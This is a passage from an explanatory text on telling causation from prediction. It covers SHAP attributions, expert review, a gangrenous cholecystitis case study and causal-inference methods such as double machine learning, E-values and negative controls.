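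Data from a new hospital separate the signal from the label less cleanly, because accuracy may also fall if the patients differ or the label means something else. DeGrave and colleagues took many of their original COVID-19 images from scientific publications, and these probably showed unusually clear signs of the disease, which could explain a drop in performance on new data. To check this, they counted new cases as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Performance was still much lower than in the internal test.

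A classifier can also stay accurate at a new hospital by using a shortcut that works at both hospitals. The position of the patient differed between positive and negative images in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, so a network that relied on position would pass part of the external test. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help wherever more men than women tested positive. A classifier that fails at a new hospital has some problem, but the failure doesn't identify it.

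### Inside a language model

Researchers can also intervene inside a neural network, between its input and its output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether SHAP values predict the effects of such interventions. It uses GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-describes the model's internal activity as 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once. These features often correspond to something a person can name.

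They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the probe. Then they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far its prediction of the next word shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". The table shows rank correlations across 116 features, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

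| Probe | Score for each feature | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average SHAP value | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Weight in the probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | Average SHAP value | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP values weakly predicted which features had large effects, but not the direction of those effects. The weak result is also fragile, because no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests when the experiment was repeated with ten random sets of 20 features. Different attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects, so their agreement is poor evidence that any of them is right.

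Part of the failure on direction has a simple explanation. For the linear probe, the average SHAP value of feature j is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ its average activity in the 2,000 sentences explained, and $\mu_j$ its average in 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference in brackets is mostly chance, and so is its sign. That would explain why the plain weights did better. SHAP values for individual sentences don't have this problem, but among active features their correlation with the direction of the effect was still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other.

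The comparison also involves two systems, since the SHAP values explain the probe while the effects are on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately. A probe can use information that GPT-2 contains but doesn't use to choose the next word, just as a classifier can use bookshelves to predict gum disease. So the correlations could be low even if SHAP described the probe perfectly. The low correlations are evidence against using a probe's attributions to decide which internal feature to change.

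Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the sentences and checked whether SHAP values picked out the internal features whose activity had changed. When they added a short clause with a positive or negative word to a neutral sentence, the AUROC was 0.79. When they deleted the only such word from a sentence, it was 0.52, which is close to guessing. Yet GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of these deletions. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

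## Turning an explanation into a hypothesis that can be tested

Experiments on a classifier can show why its prediction was wrong, but to find out why a pump broke down, someone has to turn the attribution into a claim about pumps and test it. People often make such claims without realizing it and don't test them.

### How people read explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanations to examine a classifier that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five saw SHAP values, and six worked with a model that adds up one curve per feature. The researchers had planted errors in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The predicted chance of a high income therefore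 jumped at age 38.

Only four of the 11 participants were suspicious of the age data. One of the others remarked that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another compared averages in the same data and took the matching pattern as confirmation of the SHAP chart. But both calculations used the altered ages, so their agreement didn't confirm that the pattern was real. On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers asked about, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

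Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, they scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it. One of them made sense of a scrambled chart by reasoning that a college education, full-time work and marriage indicated a high income. Another, who saw a correct chart, said that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets. Only 2% to 6% of participants, depending on the chart, could accurately describe what the scores on its axis meant.

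The survey measured understanding and trust, so the stories are only anecdotal evidence that people read explanations causally. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) measured causal beliefs more directly. They asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom using nine factors, including education, office plants and penthouse apartments. A third group also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

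For each factor, participants rated how well they expected it to predict a higher salary and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The prediction alone did not significantly change their recommendations (p = 0.74). The explanations made the recommendations stronger (p < 0.001) but did not significantly change how well participants expected the factors to predict salary (p = 0.36). The effect on recommendations was small and did not appear for education and job sector, which participants already recommended.

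In a second experiment with 271 people, half the participants read a note that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors do not necessarily cause higher salaries. Among people who saw explanations, the note lowered recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of those who saw only the prediction. But this time the prediction alone raised recommendations above those of people who heard nothing about AI (p = 0.02), so the note may not have removed the whole effect. The note also appeared on a separate page and again before the questions, which made it harder to miss than a caveat in a research article.

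A counterfactual explanation sounds more like advice than a chart of Shapley values does, so charts may have a weaker effect. But Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as strong in unfamiliar domains, where people have fewer beliefs to weigh against the explanation. A researcher looking at a newly discovered predictor is in a similar position.

### Why expert agreement is a weak check

Specialists should catch some of these mistakes, and some guidance relies on this. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, recommend failing a medical model if its main explanations depend mostly on predictors without a plausible mechanism. Ideally, a causal graph would support this check.

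Without a graph, the check could wrongly pass the subscription model, in which advertising looked like a plausible cause but had no effect. It could also wrongly fail the kidney model, in which age looked implausibly protective but was associated with a lower risk among the hospital patients.

An example with invented numbers shows how little experts' agreement can add to the evidence that a feature is a cause. Suppose 200 of a field's 1,000 highly ranked features are causes, and experts can think of a convincing mechanism for 95% of the causes and 70% of the other features. They would approve 190 causes and 560 other features, so an approved feature would have a 25% chance of being a cause, compared with 20% for all the highly ranked features. Now suppose the experts name an observation that would turn up for 80% of the causes but only 10% of the other features. It would turn up for 160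 causes and 80 other features, so a feature for which it turned up would have a 67% chance of being a cause.

An expert's objection can be more useful than approval, as long as nobody treats it as conclusive, because it gives people a reason to investigate that they don't have when an attribution looks right. When doctors objected to the idea that asthma protects pneumonia patients, they drew attention to intensive care, which the model had left out.

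### What experts can add

Experts contribute more when they answer specific questions about how the events and the records came about. Their answers supply the arrows and the missing variables for a causal graph:

- What happened first? A later event cannot cause an earlier one. The order of entries in a database can mislead, though, because a diagnosis entered on Tuesday may concern a disease that began months earlier.
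- Who decides on treatments or repairs, and on what grounds? In the factory, the maintenance team would say that it mostly visits heavily loaded machines.
- Why did somebody take this measurement? A doctor could explain that colleagues tend to skip a kidney test when a patient looks healthy.
- What did nobody record? A mechanic may judge wear by the sound of a machine and never write it down.
- What could somebody actually change? Rubber mounts and a new bearing both reduce a pump's vibration, but only the bearing might prevent a breakdown.

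The analyst should ask these questions before showing the experts the attributions, because people who have seen a chart tend to find reasons for whatever it ranks highest. Several experts should answer separately. The most senior people may not be the ones who know the answers, since a nurse, for example, may know better than a professor when the ward draws blood. If two experts disagree about an arrow, the analyst can draw both graphs and look for data that would distinguish them.

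### The procedure

The answers can then feed into five steps.

1. Restate the attribution as a claim about a specific change, a population and a period. "Vibration matters for breakdowns" could become "replacing the bearings of pumps that vibrate strongly will reduce breakdowns over the next 30 days". Writing the claim down often shows that the proposed change concerns something other than the feature, in this case the bearing.
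2. List rival explanations. The feature and the outcome may share a confounder. The outcome, or an early stage of it, may affect the feature, which is called *reverse causation*. The way cases entered the data may have created the association. The feature may be linked to the outcome through a mediator, which changes what its attribution means. Staff may have measured the feature differently in different cases. Information about the outcome may have leaked into the feature. Or the association may be due to chance.
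3. Draw a causal graph for each explanation, including any variables that nobody recorded.
4. Find an observation on which the graphs disagree. Work out what each one predicts, in numbers if possible, before looking at the data.
5. Fix the analysis in advance and run it on fresh data. If someone tests 26 features that are unrelated to the outcome and to one another, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%.

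Measurement practice and leakage are easy to forget because neither concerns the disease or the machine itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes in intensive care patients with sepsis. They warn that the frequency of measurements, local treatment rules and information from the wrong time can make such models look better than they are. Sixty-four of the studies explained their models in some way, but only three evaluated a model prospectively. Mazza and colleagues judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

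### A predictor of gangrenous cholecystitis

Gangrenous cholecystitis is an inflammation of the gallbladder in which part of the wall dies from lack of blood, and surgeons need to operate quickly. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable predictive machine learning model of gangrenous cholecystitis*, trained classifiers to recognise it before surgery. Their data came from 897 patients at a hospital in Dalian, China, who had their gallbladders removed. They used SHAP values and two other rankings to choose seven of 26 features, including whether a patient had low potassium or low sodium on admission. The best classifier distinguished gangrenous from non-gangrenous cases well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on 109 later patients.

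In Ma and colleagues' table of patient characteristics, 108 of 208 gangrenous patients (51.9%) had low potassium or sodium, compared with 85 of 689 others (12.3%). The article's text wrongly gives these shares as 87.7% for the gangrenous group and 48.1% for the other group. Those are the shares of patients *without* low values, with the two groups swapped.

The result looks plausible because the double mistake still leaves the gangrenous group with the higher figure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeat the wrong percentages in their review, *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, even though they work in a department that specialises in this kind of surgery. The percentages appear in a passage that rightly warns against reading SHAP values as causes. Checking the total would have exposed the error, because the wrong figures imply that 57% of all patients had low values,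 while the table gives 22%.

### Restating the claim

Ma and colleagues want to help surgeons recognise gangrene, which does not require low potassium or sodium to cause it. A doctor who hopes to prevent gangrene by correcting the low values, however, needs a causal claim, such as:

*Among adults admitted with cholecystitis and low potassium, but without gangrene, restoring normal potassium within 12 hours reduces the share who develop gangrene over the next three days.*

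Sodium and potassium need separate hypotheses. The classifier's feature combines the two, but they can fall for different reasons, and correcting one does not correct the other. The hypothesis that correcting low potassium protects the gallbladder also applies only to patients whose gallbladders are not yet gangrenous on admission. The data don't show which patients these were, because surgeons and pathologists identified the gangrene during or after the operation. Doctors have other reasons to correct low potassium, such as the risk to the heart, so a test only needs to determine whether doing so also protects the gallbladder.

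### Rival explanations and their predictions

Wang and colleagues suggest that the association may reflect disease severity, treatment, the hospital's measurement practices or the timing of the blood test. They also point out that everyone in the data had surgery. The table adds other rival explanations from the general list. In the graphs, "low values" means low potassium or sodium.

| Explanation | Causal graph | What it predicts |
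|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Low values → gangrene | Low values come first, and the difference remains among patients with equally severe inflammation |
| Confounder: inflammation | Low values ← inflammation → gangrene | The difference disappears among patients with equally severe inflammation |
| Confounder: high blood pressure | Low values ← diuretics ← high blood pressure → gangrene | The difference disappears among patients who take no diuretics |
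| Reverse causation | Gangrene → low values | Values fall only after the tissue begins to die |
| Selection | Low values → surgery ← gangrene | The difference shrinks in hospitals that operate on nearly everyone |
| Mediator | Low potassium → stretched gallbladder → gangrene | Potassium falls before the gallbladder stretches |
| Measurement practice | Gangrene → more blood tests → low value on record | The difference shrinks if only each patient's first test counts |
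| Leakage | Gangrene → longer surgery → low value on record | The low results date from during or after the operation |
| Chance | No arrow | The difference disappears in new patients |

If low potassium acts through a mediator, it is still a cause, because raising potassium would still help. The mediator affects how to read the attribution, though, because gallbladder width is also one of the seven features. If low potassium acted by weakening the gallbladder's muscle, the attribution could assign much of potassium's effect to the width.

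### What the published figures can rule out

The existing data are enough to weaken some of these rival explanations. The difference between 51.9% and 12.3% is 39.6 percentage points, almost 11 times its standard error of 3.7 points, so chance is not a credible explanation for the association in this hospital.

High blood pressure could explain only part of it. Diuretics, which make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, can lower both potassium and sodium, and doctors often prescribe them for high blood pressure. In the data, 35.6% of the gangrenous patients had high blood pressure, compared with 24.7% of the others. Let a be the share with low values among patients with high blood pressure, and b the share among the rest. If high blood pressure were the whole explanation, a and b would be the same with and without gangrene, and

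$$\text{difference} = (a - b)\,(35.6\% - 24.7\%) \le 10.9 \text{ points}$$

Even if every patient with high blood pressure had low values and nobody else did, this would explain little more than a quarter of the 39.6 points. Diuretics taken for heart disease could explain some more.

Selection would have to be very strong to fully explain the published figures. Surgeons might postpone an operation to correct low values first, unless they suspect gangrene. Some patients without gangrene would then recover and never enter the data. Suppose that low values are equally common in patients with and without gangrene, and that surgeons operate on everyone with gangrene. To produce the published figures, they would have to operate on patients without gangrene about 7.7 times as often when the values are normal as when they are low. Surgeons at the hospital could say from experience whether they do,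 whereas asking them whether the SHAP chart looks reasonable would reveal nothing about selection.

The way blood tests were taken and recorded could produce a difference of the right size, but only if the records differ from the published description. Suppose each blood test has a 12.3% chance of a low result, independently of the others. With five tests, the chance of at least one low result is 1 − 0.877⁵, or 48%. If the database stored the lowest result of the whole stay and sicker patients had more tests, the association could arise even if their blood was no different from other patients' on admission. Ma and colleagues write that they used values from admission, so someone who knows the database could settle this by checking when the tests were done.

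### The case for inflammation

Inflammation is the strongest rival explanation, at least for sodium. The white blood cell count, which rises with inflammation, was above the normal range in at least three quarters of the gangrenous patients and at most a quarter of the others. Anything that changes with inflammation would therefore help to separate the groups.

Experimental evidence also supports an arrow from inflammation to low sodium. *The Different Paths That Lead to Hypotonic Hyponatremia* reports that injecting people with interleukin-6, a signalling protein released during inflammation, raised their antidiuretic hormone. This hormone makes the kidneys retain water, which dilutes the sodium in the blood. Because the interleukin-6 was injected, a hidden common cause cannot explain the rise in the hormone.

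*Dysnatraemia in COVID-19* describes a study of 29 patients that supports the same hypothesis. Patients with high interleukin-6 had a median sodium of 133.1 millimoles per litre, compared with 139.6 in patients with normal levels. After patients with low sodium received a drug that blocks interleukin-6, their sodium rose from 132.4 to 139.6 within 48 hours. This evidence is weaker because the study was small and used existing records, and the patients may have improved for other reasons.

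Low sodium also accompanies severe appendicitis. *Preoperative Hyponatremia Indicates Complicated Acute Appendicitis* found it more often in patients whose appendix had died or burst. In *Usefulness of serum sodium levels as a novel marker*, low sodium was associated with about five times the odds of complicated appendicitis. We would expect this pattern if low sodium were a general sign of inflammation, but would have no reason to expect it if low sodium caused gangrene through something specific to the gallbladder. However, low sodium could also harm tissue in both organs, and according to *The Role of Hyponatremia in Identifying Complicated Cases of Acute Appendicitis*, researchers still debate how inflammation lowers sodium and how low sodium affects patients.

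The choice of features also suggests that low potassium and sodium may have stood in for inflammation in the Dalian classifier. Its 26 features did not include C-reactive protein, a common blood marker of inflammation. *Development of a multimodel predictive framework for gangrenous cholecystitis with SHAP-based interpretability* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did include it for 487 patients in Shanghai, and it became one of the two most influential predictors. The five predictors selected in that study included neither potassium nor sodium. This is only weak evidence, because models can omit a feature for many reasons, including overlap with another feature.

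Low sodium in these patients is probably at least partly an effect of inflammation, but it could also contribute to gangrene. The evidence about interleukin-6 has little bearing on potassium, which can fall when a patient vomits for days. A long illness could therefore lead to both low potassium and gangrene.

### Finding an observation that separates the explanations

One test is to compare patients with the same level of C-reactive protein. If the difference in gangrene disappeared, inflammation would seem to explain it. But gangrene itself causes inflammation, so if the tissue had begun to die before the blood test, the comparison would control for a consequence of gangrene, and the result would be hard to interpret.

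Experts could also follow only patients whose scans show no gangrene on admission. If low potassium contributes to gangrene, patients with low values should develop it later more often than the others. If gangrene instead lowers potassium, it seems there should be no difference, because the study excludes patients who already had gangrene.

However, scans miss some cases. Wang and colleagues cite a small study in which contrast-enhanced CT showed reduced blood supply in 80% of patients with gangrene. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients already have gangrene and nobody develops it later. The scan misses 40 of the 200 and raises no false alarms, so 840 patients remain. With the percentages from Dalian, these are the results at surgery:

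| Blood test on admission | Patients with a clear scan | Gangrene at surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Low values | 119 | 21 (18%) |
| Normal values | 721 | 19 (3%) |

Reverse causation alone would therefore produce a sixfold difference, which a researcher could easily mistake for proof of the causal claim. Calculating what each explanation predicts helps prevent this mistake. The comparison becomes useful only with a much better scan or a way to recognise new gangrene.

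A more promising approach is to study patients whose potassium is low for a reason unrelated to the gallbladder, such as taking diuretics. Researchers could look at patients who were already being treated for high blood pressure when they developed cholecystitis, and compare those who took diuretics with those who took calcium channel blockers, which have little effect on potassium. If low potassium contributes to gangrene, gangrene should be more common in the diuretic group. If inflammation or reverse causation explains the correlation instead, the groups should not differ, because neither affects which drug a patient was taking before the attack. High blood pressure would not explain a difference either, because both groups have it. Selection could still create a difference if the study included only patients who had surgery, so the researchers would also need to follow patients who did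 not.

Prescribing doctors would know the weaknesses of this comparison best. They may prefer diuretics for patients with weak hearts, whose gallbladders may also get less blood. The drugs might also affect the gallbladder other than through potassium. The comparison also covers only potassium that was low before the attack, while the original claim covers any low value on admission. Even if the comparison indicated that low potassium is harmful, a separate test would be needed to see whether correcting it in hospital helps.

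### Fixing the analysis and finding fresh data

The expected difference determines how much data the comparison needs. In Dalian, 56% of the patients with low values had gangrene, compared with 14% of the rest. Suppose the whole 42-point difference is causal, and diuretics increase the share of patients with low values from 12% to 25%. The diuretic group should then have 0.13 × 42, or about 5.4 points, more gangrene. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the comparison needs about 900 patients in each group. If only part of the 42 points is causal, it needs many more.

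Before seeing any outcomes, the researchers should write down which drugs count, how long before the attack a patient must have taken them, which common causes the analysis adjusts for and which result would count against the claim. Otherwise they can choose the analysis that best fits the claim after seeing the results. Two blood values, three cut-offs for "low" and four sets of adjustments allow 24 analyses, and one of them may support the claim by chance.

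The hypothesis came from the data of the 897 patients, so it has to be tested on other patients. The 109 later patients from Dalian are too few, and they come from the same hospital, with the same surgeons and measurement practices. New records would have to contain the actual potassium and sodium values, the time of each test, the patient's drugs and when the symptoms began. The Shanghai hospital recorded the duration of the illness, but only 94 of its 487 patients had gangrene, so such a study would have to combine data from several hospitals.

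## Testing the hypothesis with data already collected

A study of potassium and gangrene would have to use records that hospitals made for other purposes. Nobody assigned the recorded treatments at random, so every method of analysing the records needs an assumption about why some cases got the treatment and others did not. The factory is a good place to try these methods because we already know that visits lower the average risk of failure by 7.5 percentage points, even though 25% of visited machines fail and only 16% of unvisited ones do.

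### Adjusting for measured common causes

If the factory recorded load, an analyst can compare visited and unvisited machines under the same load, much as researchers compared an AI agent's attempts at the same task. Back-door adjustment then averages the differences over all machines:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_c \bigl[P(y \mid x = 1, c) - P(y \mid x = 0, c)\bigr]\,P(c)$$

Here x = 1 means a visit, y is a failure and c is the load. Half the machines run under heavy load, so the effect of a visit on the failure rate is 0.5 × (30 − 40) + 0.5 × (5 − 10) = −7.5 points.

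Weighting the machines gives the same answer. Among 1,000 machines, the team visits 400 under heavy load and 100 under light load. Each visited machine gets a weight of one divided by its chance of a visit, so 1/0.8 = 1.25 under heavy load and 1/0.2 = 5 under light load. Each group then counts as 500 machines, as it would if the team visited every machine, and the weighted failure rate is 17.5%. The same calculation for unvisited machines gives 25%.

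With real data the two calculations can disagree, because each relies on a different statistical model. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, studied 1,461 Americans to see whether those with a very low income in 1971 were more likely to die by 1992. After adjusting for the same five variables, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.27 with the first method and 1.43 with weighting.

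### Variables to leave out

Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. An analyst should leave out mediators (such as hypertension in the smoking example), colliders (such as the glucose reading) and consequences of the outcome (such as D-dimer).

A less obvious mistake is to adjust for something that affects only the treatment. Visits vary partly because of load and partly for reasons that don't bias the estimate, such as the technicians' rota. When load is missing from the data, adjusting for the rota removes only the harmless variation, so load accounts for a larger share of what remains. In a linear model, if the rota explains half of the variation in visits, adjusting for it doubles the bias from load.

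Inoue and colleagues recommend a rule that doesn't require knowing the whole causal graph. The expert adjusts for every variable that precedes the treatment and affects the treatment, the outcome or both, except those that affect the outcome only through the treatment. If a common cause is missing, the expert includes a stand-in for it, such as the operators' rough record of load.

Even this rule requires knowing which variable changed first. Many studies of exercise measure obesity only once, at the start, so obesity may have made people less active, or years of inactivity may have made them obese. Inoue and colleagues report that when researchers can't tell which came first, they sometimes publish results both with and without adjustment for obesity.

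Choosing variables by how well they predict the outcome can go wrong, as it does for classifiers. In the income study, an automatic procedure that kept only good predictors of death dropped race and education, though both belonged in the analysis according to the graph that Inoue and colleagues assumed. Leaving them out raised the risk ratio from 1.27 to 1.46.

### Double machine learning

Comparing machines with the same load is easy because load has two values. With seven variables that can each take many values, few customers match on all of them. *Double machine learning* uses flexible predictive models instead. It has three steps:

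1. Train a model to predict the treatment from the possible common causes, and subtract the prediction from each case's actual treatment.
2. Train a second model to predict the outcome from the same variables, and subtract that prediction from the actual outcome.
3. Fit a line that predicts what is left of the outcome from what is left of the treatment. Its slope is the estimated effect.

In the factory, the first model predicts a visit with a probability of 0.8 under heavy load and 0.2 under light load. The second model predicts a failure rate of 32% under heavy load and 9% under light load.

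| Machines | Visit minus prediction | Failure rate minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load, visited | 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 | 30 − 32 = −2 |
| Heavy load, not visited | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 40 − 32 = +8 |
| Light load, visited | 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| Light load, not visited | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 10 − 9 = +1 |

Each additional visit is associated with 10 points less failure under heavy load and 5 points less under light load. The line fitted to all the machines has a slope of −7.5, the average of −10 and −5, because visits are equally hard to predict under both loads. If visits varied more under one load, the line would give that load more weight.

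Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that if an analyst skips the first step and subtracts only a prediction of the outcome, errors in that prediction carry over into the estimated effect. Models with a complexity penalty routinely make such errors. When the analyst subtracts both predictions, the remaining bias depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors, so it is much smaller than either error when both are small.

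Flexible models can also memorise their training cases, which makes the leftovers too small. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) addresses this with *cross-fitting*. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts and makes the predictions for each part using models trained on the other four.

Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning to the subscription data, in which SHAP had made advertising look useful and discounts look harmful. They correctly found no evidence that advertising spending had an effect (p = 0.85) when they used the other seven features as controls. But they estimated a large negative effect for discounts, although the true effect is small and positive.

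The data included the common causes behind advertising spending but not the one behind discounts, the customer's need for the product. No model could subtract the influence of need, so the leftover discount was still partly a sign of low need. SHAP and double machine learning agree about discounts because both analyses lack this variable, so their agreement is not evidence that discounts do harm. An analyst could discover the problem by asking the sales staff how they decide who gets a discount.

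The results can also depend on which predictive models the analyst chooses. Ahrens and colleagues re-analysed data from an online job platform to estimate how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job, using the text of the job descriptions as controls. Different reasonable models gave estimates that differed enough to change the economic conclusion. They recommend checking several models, and they stress that the method is useful only after the researcher has decided which assumptions link the data to the effect.

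### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When a common cause may be missing, an analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to account for the whole association. Its own associations with the exposure and with the outcome would each have to be at least as strong as the one it explains. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning in a 1959 article on smoking and lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that people's constitution might both incline them to smoke and give them lung cancer. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits the article with a "deathblow" to this hypothesis.

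VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a sharper version, the *E-value*. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden common cause would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the variables already adjusted for, to explain the association away. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse.

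In the factory without a record of load, RR is 25/16 = 1.56, and the E-value is 1.56 + √(1.56 × 0.56) = 2.5. A hidden cause could produce the whole association if it were 2.5 times as common among visited machines and multiplied the risk of failure by 2.5, but not if both ratios were smaller.

Load is stronger on both counts. Heavy load is four times as common among visited machines as among unvisited ones (80% against 20%). It multiplies the risk of failure by 4 without a visit and by 6 with one, and the calculation uses the larger figure. The largest factor by which such a cause can distort the risk ratio is

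$$B = \frac{4 \times 6}{4 + 6 - 1} = 2.67$$

Dividing 1.56 by 2.67 gives 0.59, so load could make visits look harmful even if they reduced the risk by up to 41%. The true risk ratio is 17.5/25 = 0.70, a reduction of 30%. The E-value comes from the same formula and is the strength that both associations, if equally strong, would need for B to equal the observed risk ratio.

In a real example from VanderWeele and Ding, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants who were exclusively breastfed. The study had adjusted for income, education and several other variables, but not for the mother's smoking. The E-value for the risk ratio of 3.9 is 7.2. If smoking quadrupled the infants' risk and were twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, B would be 1.6, which would leave a risk ratio of at least 2.4. To account for chance, VanderWeele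 and Ding also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. That end is 1.8, and its E-value is 3.0.

An E-value doesn't show whether a strong enough common cause exists. The maintenance team would know that load easily exceeds an E-value of 2.5, but an analyst who knew nothing about the factory might find that value reassuringly high. There is no general threshold for a large E-value. Several hidden causes may together explain an association that none could explain alone, and a hidden cause that is strong enough by the E-value can still explain little if it is rare.

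The E-value also measures robustness only to confounding. In the Dalian data, 56% of patients with low potassium or sodium had gangrene, compared with 14% of the rest. This gives a risk ratio of 3.9 and an E-value of 7.3, as high as in the breastfeeding study. But a high E-value doesn't rule out reverse causation or selection bias.

Many researchers report E-values without the context that makes them useful. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) discusses a review of 87 articles that used them. Only 39% of the articles named a specific variable that might be a hidden common cause, and 38% gave no E-value for the confidence interval. VanderWeele and Mathur suggest comparing the E-value with how strongly the measured variables are associated with the outcome. For a pump, a mechanic could add which unrecorded conditions matter more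 than the measured variables.

### Negative controls

A *negative control* is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, or a treatment that cannot affect the outcome, but that shares the suspected hidden causes of the one being studied. Because neither kind of control involves a causal effect, an association between the treatment and the outcome reveals bias.

Suppose the factory has no record of load but records broken conveyor belts, which the maintenance team never touches. Belts break on 15% of heavily loaded machines and 5% of the others. If 80% of visited machines and 20% of unvisited ones are heavily loaded, then 13% of visited machines have a broken belt (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5), compared with 7% of unvisited ones (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5). Visits can't break belts, so the analyst knows the two groups differed in some other way.

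Chemaitelly, Ayoub and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing healthy vaccinee effect in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies*, ran such a check on data from Qatar. They paired each of 812,583 people who had received two vaccine doses with an unvaccinated person who had the same sex, age group, nationality, existing illnesses and infection history. The negative control was death from causes other than COVID-19.

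Vaccinated people died of other causes at 0.76 times the rate of unvaccinated people, and at only 0.35 times the rate in the first six months. Chemaitelly and colleagues attribute this to seriously ill and less mobile people being less likely to get vaccinated. Their records listed illnesses but not how close to death a person was, so even careful matching left a large difference in health.

The result is compatible with an effective vaccine. The ratio for severe, critical or fatal COVID-19 was 0.04. If the difference in health biased this ratio as much as it biased the ratio for other deaths in the first six months, the corrected ratio would be about 0.04/0.35 = 0.11, which is still strong protection. This correction is rough because poor health may not affect both outcomes equally.

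A negative control is weaker evidence when it shows no association than when it shows one. If belts broke equally often under any load, the factory's check would show no association, but load would still distort the comparison of failures. Someone who knows the machines therefore has to confirm that the hidden cause affects the control.

### Other sites and other periods

If visits prevent failures, they should also prevent them in other factories. An association that comes from one maintenance team's habits may disappear where another team plans its visits differently.

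Suppose a second factory has the same machines but visits half of them by rota, regardless of load. In that factory, 17.5% of visited machines fail, compared with 25% of unvisited ones. The apparent effect changes from +9 points to −7.5, so the analyst should check how each factory chooses which machines to visit. A third factory that, like the first, favours heavily loaded machines would show +9 again. Agreement between factories is useful evidence only if they differ in whatever might have created the association.

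In the Qatar study, the ratio for deaths from other causes rose from 0.35 in the first six months to 1.52 afterwards, when vaccinated people died of them more often than unvaccinated people. A constant effect of the vaccine cannot explain this rise, but changes in who remained in each group could, since many of the frailest unvaccinated people died early.

Yet the same bias can appear in many places. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes a study of nearly 7 million people in which the ratio for deaths from causes other than COVID-19 was between 0.38 and 0.48 after one or two doses of an mRNA vaccine. In Milwaukee, unvaccinated people had more than twice the risk of such deaths that vaccinated people had. Very ill people probably tend to miss vaccinations everywhere, so anyone who relied on replication alone would conclude that the vaccine prevents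 deaths of all kinds.

Real causal effects can also vary between sites. In a factory where 90% of the machines run under heavy load, visits would lower the risk by 9.5 points on average instead of 7.5. Experts therefore need to explain a difference between sites before counting it as evidence against a causal claim.

### Natural experiments: instrumental variables

In a *natural experiment*, a rule, a date or an accident determines who gets a treatment, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Researchers can use one even when important common causes are missing from the data. Dillon and colleagues think the subscription company can learn the effect of discounts only from a natural experiment or a real one as long as need is unmeasured.

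An *instrumental variable* changes the chance of treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a second technician works in half of the weeks, and the rota is unrelated to the state of the machines. In those weeks the team visits 90% of heavily loaded machines and 40% of the rest. In the remaining weeks it visits 70% of heavily loaded machines and none of the rest. The overall shares are still 80% and 20%.

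The analyst, who has no record of load, sees that the visit rate is 65% in weeks with the second technician and 35% in the others. The failure rates are 19.5% and 21.5%. Dividing one difference by the other gives the effect of a visit:

$$\frac{19.5 - 21.5}{0.65 - 0.35} = -6.7 \text{ points}$$

The estimate has the right sign, but its size differs from −7.5 because it applies to machines that get a visit only when the second technician is there. These include 40% of the lightly loaded machines but only 20% of the heavily loaded ones, which benefit more from visits.

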